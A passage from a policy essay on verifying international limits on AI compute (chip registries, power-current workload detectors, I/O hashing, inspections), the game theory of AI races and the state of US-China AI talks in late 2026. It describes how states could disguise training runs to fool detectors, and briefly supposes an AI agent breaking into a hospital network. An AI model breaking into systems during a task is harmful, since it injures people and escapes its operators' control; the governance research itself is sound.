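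Electricity records can also help investigators identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But cold stores, smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and investigators need the power company's help to see the records. A small data centre drawing 100 kilowatts could resemble millions of businesses in the United States alone.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. A state that was trying could weaken each signal. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. A site that large could exceed even the loosest proposed cap within a year.

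As thresholds fall, finding hidden sites becomes unworkable before the other two tasks do, because those begin with chips that inspectors already know about. A lower threshold means more chips to track and monitor, which costs more, but inspectors can handle each one as before. When they search for hidden sites, however, they have to look for weaker signals in more buildings. Better algorithms make the search harder even if the legal threshold doesn't change. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a hidden site with 1,000 chips can do after two years nearly what one with 10,000 could do at the start.

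If tracking works, no new chips reach hidden sites, so the only chips left to find are those sold before tracking began, and these slowly wear out. Every month of untracked sales adds to their number, so governments would benefit from starting a registry long before they agreed on any limits.

People may notice secret uses of chips that satellites miss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, partly because none of them needs new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254, so a secret project of that size would have many possible informants. But a government could choose a smaller, more loyal team, and AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, so the number of people who would have to keep the secret is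 probably falling.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors at a known data centre want to learn whether the operator did the work it declared and whether the chips did anything else. The crudest method is to station inspectors on site, point tamper-proof cameras at the machines and switch off any chips whose work the operator can't explain. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this task solvable today because complete shutdown is always available as a last resort. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that access to the building can often make up for missing technology. But idle chips are expensive, so the more technical methods exist mainly to let permitted work continue.

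One option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links outside it. A slow link can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange while training a model together. This setup would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Ansari is more sceptical because newer training methods can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. States would therefore have to keep lowering a bandwidth limit, as they would a compute cap.

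Inspectors could also measure a chip's electric current, which varies in different patterns when the chip trains a model and when it runs one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, and it raised an alarm when the current departed from the patterns of that work. It caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

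This result is better than those from earlier experiments with detectors that learned from examples of forbidden work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) collected 1,610 recordings, including 680 of attempts at disguise. According to Kimpson, its method recognised training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models but caught only 48–88% of one kind of disguised training, until an additional test raised that to at least 98%.

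Kimpson's sensor is far from ready for a real data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also found that if the recordings of permitted work included some training, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the detector with a known training job, but that exposes only some of these failures.

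Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. During training, the operator saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. Inspectors pick an interval at random, load the copy from its start on a computer that both sides trust, repeat the training and compare the result with the copy from its end. The two may differ slightly even when the operator is honest, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Some invented records could therefore pass the check, and researchers have not yet found a complete defence against them.

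Inspectors would then add up the chip-hours used by the declared jobs. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for 7 million, nearly 3% is missing, which could be maintenance or a secret project. For a company with a million chips, 3% is equivalent to 30,000 chips running full-time. If those were H100s, they could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. A treaty with a very low cap would need much more exact accounting.

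Features inside the chips could provide those accounts. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could record every job and sign the record with a secret key. No other method gives such a direct view, but the chips would have to be trustworthy. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. If a flaw turned up in four million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also have to trust each other's chips.

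A separate security processor could be attached to existing AI chips inside a sealed case, so the chips would not need to be replaced. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari found no working prototype.

### How inspectors could avoid learning secrets

Companies and governments will resist checks that expose model weights, training methods or users' data. Much of the research on verification is about how to confirm a claim without seeing this information.

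Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would calculate a hash of all the data that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but can't practically be used to reconstruct the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work and check that it was legal. The sampling formula for chip registries also applies here, so 3,200 checks would probably expose an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records.

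An optical splitter would also protect the operator by sending it a copy of everything that went to the inspectors, so it could confirm that only hashes left the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few engineers' wages for several months, plus parts. The design would not prevent secret work inside the data centre, though it would make the results hard to get out, provided inspectors were sure that they had covered every connection.

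Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the secure facility. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected side would guard the area around them and limit what left it. A company could then bring in its model knowing that only test results would leave. If each test returned just "pass" or "fail", a thousand tests would reveal at most a thousand bits of information, whereas a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion.

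The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined to pilot a version of this that relies on security features in chips. The pilot shows that the method can work between willing partners. Rival governments would be harder to satisfy, and Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

Inspectors would still learn where the data centres were and how many chips they held, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The location of data centres seems the easiest secret to give up, because anyone can already look up the sites that hold nearly half of the world's AI compute.

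### How soon the methods could be ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods on a four-step scale, on which "near-term" means that a method needs engineering but no basic research. The ratings are one researcher's judgement based on published work, so secret government projects may be further along.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of factories and data centres | Ready | Needs many inspectors and permission to enter |
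| Cloud companies' billing records | Ready | Omit chips that companies own and use themselves |
| Power monitoring | Ready for finding large loads | Cannot by itself distinguish AI from other computing |
| Recognising training from a chip's activity | Ready if the operator cooperates, near-term if not | Disguised work |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Older and smuggled chips |
| Remote location checks | Near-term as software | Theft of a chip's secret key |
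| Proof that training happened as declared | Needs research | Invented records |
| Meters that count operations inside chips | Needs research | Tampering by the owner |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve | Speculative | No prototype |

The methods a treaty needs most tend to be the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. If work began now, they would be in place between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which could make it harder for governments to make every manufacturer include them.

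An agreement made sooner would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, sales records and informants. These methods could probably expose a very large violation, such as a forbidden training run that used 100,000 chips for months. They would be much less reliable at exposing a project that used a few thousand chips, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to prevent those projects too.

### Counting chips for permits and taxes

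A permit for computing capacity is easier to check than a ban on certain kinds of training. To check a permit, officials need to know how many chips a company has, how fast they are and where they are, but not what they compute. A registry with random inspections would provide most of this information, and companies could keep their code and data private.

Small errors also matter less when governments are collecting a fee than when they are enforcing a ban. Suppose they charged $1,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, a price invented for illustration, and missed 2% of the world's 17.1 million. They would lose about $340 million out of $17.1 billion, which most tax authorities would consider a good result. Under a ban, the same 340,000 missing chips could be a disaster, because together they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months. If the permits also enforce a safety limit, the missing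 chips are just as dangerous as under a ban.

However, fees would give more people a reason to cheat. Most owners of AI chips have no plans for a forbidden training run, but every owner would save money by leaving some chips off the register. Companies might also choose hardware to suit the formula. If the fee depended on peak operations per second, buyers would prefer chips with faster memory, because those chips would do more useful work for the same fee. But companies that had paid would want officials to catch competitors that hadn't.

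A government's incentive to count chips accurately depends on who receives the money. A government that keeps the revenue will want to count its companies' chips carefully. If it has to pass the revenue to a global fund, each chip it overlooks saves its companies money and costs it nothing. A national dividend could therefore rely on the national tax office, while a global one would need foreign inspectors or some reward for honest counting.

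A tax on the use of chips is harder to check. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, but a customer can divide its work among several providers. As with a token tax, there is no bill when a company uses its own chips.

A meter inside each chip would count all of the chip's use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, not for resisting tampering by an owner who wants a lower bill. One proposal would add thousands of tiny circuits to each chip, together taking up less than 1% of its area. They would count down a prepaid allowance and stop the chip when the allowance ran out, like a prepaid electricity meter.

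Such a meter would make unpaid use very difficult, but whoever sold the allowances could also shut down another country's AI. Ansari expects many states to refuse to give anyone that power. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger, but nobody has worked out the details.

Officials can check taxes on sales or profits without inspecting chips, by comparing a company's accounts with its customers' payments. But they would not detect a forbidden training run from those accounts, because a model brings in no revenue until its developer puts it to use.

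## Why have states not agreed?

Even if governments could count every chip in the world, they would still have to want a treaty, and in September 2026 neither the United States nor China seemed to want one. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. A week earlier, after American AI executives had called for a joint slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

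States have refused for several reasons, and addressing one may do nothing about another. Better inspection, for example, makes cheating less attractive but doesn't give a government that expects to win the race a reason to stop.

### The temptation to race

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraining AI development and racing. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's result is listed first.

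| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states, A and B, each do better by racing, whatever the other does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

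An agreement can change the result by giving each state something to lose. Suppose the 3 includes a share of revenue from a common fund, and this share is worth r. A state that races in secret keeps its share unless inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p. Its expected result is then 4 − p × r, so restraint is the best answer to restraint if

3 > 4 − p × r, or p × r > 1

With a 90% chance of detection, a share worth a little over 1.1 is enough. With a 50% chance, the share has to be worth more than 2. With a 20% chance, it would have to be worth more than 5, which is impossible because the whole deal is worth only 3.

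Even with a generous fund, the bad outcome of mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone. If B is racing, the agreement has collapsed and A has no share to lose, so A again chooses between 1 and 2. Two states that are already racing would therefore have to stop together.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets the same result from a more detailed model of a pause between a leading country and a follower. In Gan's example, a successful secret advance gains a country 0.7 compared with compliance, while discovery in time reduces its payoff by 2.2. A 32% chance of detection (0.7 ÷ 2.2) is therefore enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so the pause is safe only if both governments value the gains and losses as the model assumes.

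David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" in a deal with China, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His doubt about verification is too pessimistic for very large training runs but reasonable for small ones.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The dilemma depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. A state that raced alone might lose control of what it built, which could make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. If the payoff fell to 2.5, each state would do best to show restraint when the other did, even without a fund. Each would still do best to race if the other raced, so the only problem would be whether each could trust the other to show restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

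Suppose state A gets 3 if both it and state B hold back, 1 if only A does, 2.5 if only B does, and 2 if both race. A then does better on average by holding back if it believes the chance that B will hold back is above two-thirds. If a mutual race is more dangerous and gives each state 1.5, the threshold falls to 50%. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude from this that inspection that is far from perfect could still make cooperation possible, because the worse a race would be, the less trust states need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also rank the outcomes in a way that makes trust the main obstacle.

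*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula doesn't reduce security when AI becomes more dangerous, so racing is the better choice by assumption. The dispute is about what governments fear most, which the mathematics can't settle.

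What the mathematics can do is show how much fear a pause would need. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a race to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure how bad that catastrophe would be against the value of winning safely. Take two equally capable states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and suppose the loser of the race gets nothing. Their formulas then give three ranges:

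- If leaders think a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on trust.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more afraid of AI. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in his UN speech he compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, which he also dismissed. A president who sees little danger sees himself in a prisoner's dilemma, even if researchers are right that the actual danger makes it an assurance game.

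### A leader and a follower

The superpowers are not equally advanced in AI. In June, Sacks estimated that the American lead was only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. People who think this way believe a pause would give up that lead and gain nothing in return.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, makes a more elaborate case for staying ahead. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models. It thinks these could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It supports talks with China on safety but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. It also argues that in a close race, companies skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. In September its chief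 executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and for cooperation with China, but wanted to keep the chip restrictions.

Chinese officials object to being kept in second place. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and criticised the overuse of national security arguments (Hürriyet Daily News, *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI*, 2026). The fear of being kept behind has some basis, because a treaty that froze chip holdings at present levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much AI compute as China.

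The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". But Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the foreign ministry had responded to the essay's framing and had not taken a position on any particular way to slow development. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive effects of any plan that also protects the American lead. Before the leaders' September meeting, an account linked to Chinese state media said the United States must first show that safety rules bind its own companies. Washington could meet that condition without giving up any chips, and doing so would test whether Beijing is sincere.

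The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames American chip controls for blocking any international AI safety regime. That seems overstated, because the United States and China agreed in late 2024, while the controls were in force, that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Limits on compute would be much harder to combine with the controls, though, because both concern the same chips.

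Roussel's model only partly supports Anthropic's claim that a large lead helps negotiations. With a larger American lead, a pause requires less trust between the United States and China, but China's leaders must fear a catastrophe more. Suppose the United States would win nine times out of ten if both countries followed the same policy. It would then be willing to pause even while China raced, as long as its leaders thought a catastrophe about as bad as winning is good. China would race against a paused United States unless its leaders thought a catastrophe at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, because a country that will probably lose anyway has more reason to gamble. Between equals, that threshold is 1.6. Above 3.7, mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome, whereas equals could remain stuck in a race until they thought a catastrophe 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

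A payment could help secure an agreement if the leading state would gain less from an equal deal than from a race. Suppose a race would give the United States 3.5 and China 0.5, while mutual restraint would give each of them 3. The United States would refuse the deal, even though it raises the total from 4 to 6. If China paid the United States between 0.5 and 2.5, both would be better off than in a race.

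China might compensate the United States through trade concessions, since a lower cap on Chinese chips would contradict its demand for equal rights. Most plans for sharing AI income would instead send money from the United States to countries that are behind it in AI. That may be fair, but it makes a deal less attractive to the United States, which would have to give up the most.

### Promises that a shift in power could break

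A state may also refuse an offer if it doubts that the payments will continue. Suppose the United States offers China $20 billion a year forever in return for restraint, and racing is worth $120 billion to China. If China values each year's payment at 90% of the previous year's, the promise is worth $200 billion and China should accept. But Chinese leaders may expect American AI to be so powerful after five years that the United States could stop paying without consequences. They would then count only the first five payments, worth $82 billion, and refuse.

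Raising the payment to $30 billion would fix this, because five payments would then be worth $123 billion. In general, the weaker side needs its money, or an asset it can keep, before power shifts. Permanent shares in an American company wouldn't be such an asset if an American court or Congress could cancel them.

The leader has a similar worry about the follower, and in Gan's model the risk grows during a pause. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it would have less and less left to copy. But both countries can keep adding chips while they pause, so a follower that cheated after a year of compliance would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7.

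The leader therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and restart its own programme. Inspections have to become more frequent, and eventually they cost more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, this happens once a rival would need less than 6.9 months to catch up.

| Assumption | How long both countries still have reason to pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
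| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |

The pause in Plan A would last five years, longer than any of these. The exact dates mean little, since Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration and had no evidence to guide some of them. It is more believable that a pause becomes more fragile with time if it lets countries stockpile chips. This supports Davidson's suggestion of freezing the number of chips first. It also gives Anthropic's position some support, because a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, leaving much less time to respond.

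A member might also break the deal openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that this restarts the race, so the defector gains a head start but loses the protection the deal gave it. If inspectors notice almost immediately, the head start is useful only to a defector that can do something decisive within hours. Fast detection therefore helps against open violations as well as secret cheating, provided the other side has kept the means to respond.

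### States that stay outside

Countries that never sign an agreement would still benefit if the superpowers made AI safer. Suppose ten middle-sized countries could each earn $20 billion a year by hosting data centres that exceed the agreement's limits, and each host adds $5 billion a year to the expected damage from AI in every one of the ten. If only one country hosts them, it gains $15 billion a year overall. If all ten do, each earns $20 billion but suffers $50 billion in expected damage, so each is $30 billion a year worse off than if none had. A country that then stopped alone would lose a further $15 billion a year, because it would give up $20 billion in earnings to avoid $5 billion in damage.

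Members could pay each country slightly more than $15 billion a year to turn the data centres away, but other governments might then threaten to host some in order to be paid. Refusing to supply chips to non-members would be cheaper, and it should work on countries that cannot make their own. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could together bring in nearly every other state, with economic sanctions for those that hold out. That is plausible if the two cooperate, but if they don't, a country that one of them cuts off can turn to the other.

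The United States and China have been gathering separate groups of partners. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, agreed to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group working on AI supply chains that includes Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia. Just before the UN meetings in September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed. All other countries together have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, so they could not impose an effective limit on their own.

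Some organisation would also have to decide who is a member, count chips and hold any shared money. The US government has worked against creating such an organisation. Before a meeting of G20 technology ministers in September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

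All G20 members, including China and Russia, then endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the principles call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) emphasises research, commercialisation and adoption. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles in December.

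The principles aren't binding, so the United States and China could still set up an inspectorate later. But any government that opposes one can quote the principles as an agreed text. China's endorsement of them is also a reason to doubt that its support for global AI governance extends to limits. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026), issued at the conference China held in July, called for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and power, so that poorer countries could benefit equally from AI. China could pursue that aim by spreading AI more widely, without restraining anyone.

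### Politics at home

Governments also answer to companies and voters. Reddy, in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, writes that competition prevents both companies and countries from slowing down. A treaty could relieve this pressure on companies, which may be why some of their leaders want one. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman went to the United Nations to ask for AI oversight. Yet three weeks earlier, at the G20 meeting, Altman had joined Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in supporting Washington's hands-off approach. The two positions are compatible if Altman wants light rules for ordinary AI products and limits on the most dangerous systems, but they give politicians a mixed message.

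Chipmakers have a clearer interest in selling more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that Nvidia has lobbied constantly for permission to sell advanced chips to China. It also estimates that the safety rules then under discussion in America would add only 1–2% to the cost of training, which would shrink a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold, while large chip exports could shrink it to about twofold. These are rough estimates, but even if the rules cost ten times as much, they would reduce the advantage much less than the exports could. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure rules because of China, but it doesn't answer the same objection to a treaty cap, because a cap would be meant to stop American companies from using their advantage.

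Elections shorten the period over which leaders weigh costs and benefits. Roussel and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their model, since an American president's party has to compete for votes every four years even if restraint would serve the country better over twenty. The costs of a limit, such as lower share prices and cancelled data centres, would appear quickly, but nobody would see the disaster it prevented. Altman suggested a more immediate reward, saying that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. A few days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

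A US president who signed a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 could always block it. The Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Presidents can join some agreements without the Senate, but their successors can leave just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. A country asked to dismantle data centres would want a more durable commitment, and a treaty with Senate consent would be somewhat more durable. Any payments to other countries would also need money from Congress.

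China's leaders face no comparable vote, but they have their own security concerns. In September the minister of state security warned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. That fear could make Beijing want limits on American AI, but it is an equally good reason to build stronger Chinese models.

### What payments have bought before

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the world's dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The authority would also have developed nuclear power for everyone's benefit. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the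 Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A larger share of civilian nuclear power would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had the bomb, and then trust the Americans to disarm. Stalin might have refused any terms, so the case doesn't prove that a better sequence would have worked. But an AI agreement that required China to stop now in return for American restraint later would have the same defect, however much money came with it. Each country would take less risk if both took small steps at the same time.

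The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was far more successful. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The others promised not to acquire any, in return for recognition of their right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. Nearly every country eventually joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

It is hard to tell how much the offer of reactor technology helped persuade countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many had no prospect of building a bomb and didn't want their neighbours to get one. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built one, but they had American military protection, which was probably worth more to them than help with reactors. A limit on frontier AI would also require the leading powers to stop first, which the treaty did not.

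Countries that are paid in technology may also misuse it. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI treaty that rewarded restraint with chips would run a similar risk, which is another reason to pay in cash.

The best evidence that payments can persuade states to join an agreement comes from the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still held back because replacing the chemicals would be expensive. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay those extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Every UN member state has since ratified the protocol. Gan, drawing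 on work by the economist Scott Barrett, notes that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply.

The fund solved a free-rider problem under unusually good conditions. The rich countries already wanted to phase out the chemicals, and manufacturers could make substitutes, so officials could estimate what each factory's conversion would cost. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

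Frontier AI has no equivalent substitute, and a hidden training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure. A similar fund could still pay middle-sized countries to turn away unlicensed data centres, because they would mostly be giving up income. The United States and China, however, would be giving up a chance at military superiority, and neither can safely sell that if the other might later become strong enough to stop paying.

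## What would show that an agreement is getting closer?

A treaty on compute would probably come in stages, as most arms control has. The table below lists seven steps that outsiders could observe, with a test for each and where the United States and China stood on it in early December 2026.

| Step | What would count | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Officials meet on a fixed schedule, even during a dispute | Partly: three summits this year, but no public schedule |
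| Incident notification | One government warns the other about its own accident and gets an answer | Agreed in September, with no publicly known alert |
| Shared measures of capability | Both run the same tests on their models and exchange the results | Expected talks on testing methods, but no common test |
| Declarations of hardware | Each lists its chips and data centres, and the other can check the list | None announced |
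| Joint trials of verification | Inspectors from both countries check a working data centre in each | None announced |
| Reciprocal limits | Both give up something they would otherwise do, and each can confirm it | None on compute |
| Pooled revenue | AI income from one country enters a fund that it doesn't control alone | None |

The steps run roughly from easy to hard, but governments may skip some or stop halfway. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later they signed a ban on most nuclear tests, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

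### Why costly steps are better evidence

A government that would never accept limits may still be happy to hold talks, because talks cost little and look responsible. It is much less likely to give a rival an accurate list of its data centres. An observer can put this into numbers with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a willing government takes the step ÷ chance that an unwilling one does)

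Suppose the observer starts with a 10% chance that a government would accept limits on compute. The other percentages here are also invented.

| Step | A willing government takes it | An unwilling one takes it | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on safe AI | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Accurate list of chips | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |

The statement barely raises the estimate, while the list raises it fivefold. But refusing to make the statement would be a worse sign than refusing to hand over the list, because a willing government would rarely refuse something so easy. Easy steps are therefore most informative when governments stop taking them.

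The list of sites is good evidence only if the other side can check it, because otherwise a government risks almost nothing by giving a false one. Epoch AI already uses satellite images to study large American sites, so leaving one out would be risky. Chinese sites are harder to check from public sources, so Washington would have to rely more on its intelligence agencies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

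Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they established the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising another exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title doesn't mean that either country has taken a position on systems that far exceed human abilities.

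War on the Rocks (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict. They restrict nothing and include no verification. Similar measures were still useful in the Cold War. Washington used its hotline to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and the two governments later added centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

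The incident channel needs a lot of work before anyone can use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. By mid-November, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

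The next serious AI accident could test whether an agreement is getting closer. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, the US government would have to decide whether to admit it before China found out. A prompt warning would be good evidence of progress because it would be embarrassing to give. Chinese officials would also have to take the call, and in February 2023 they refused American calls on the existing military hotline about a suspected spy balloon.

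Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such talks could lead to shared measures of capability. But the publicly reported results of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November include no common test, and it is unclear whether the Dialogue held a separate session.

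The main result was Bessent's announcement that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement is broader than the 2024 one between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. China's account is more cautious. In it, China promises to keep AI under human control but names no limits on military systems (the Czech news site Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

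TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither leader has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because a satellite can't show whether a person or a program gave an order. The understanding also leaves both countries free to build and train whatever they like, so it is closer to a joint statement than to a reciprocal limit.

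Trump's remarks have changed more than the agreements have. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details or date, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The announcement is some evidence that an agreement is getting closer, because it contradicts his earlier position, but a published text would be much stronger evidence.

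Chips are a bigger obstacle. Before the September summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the AI talks would not cover export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. China is unlikely to declare its chips in talks that exclude the controls on which chips it can buy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

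### Unofficial talks and visits to nuclear sites

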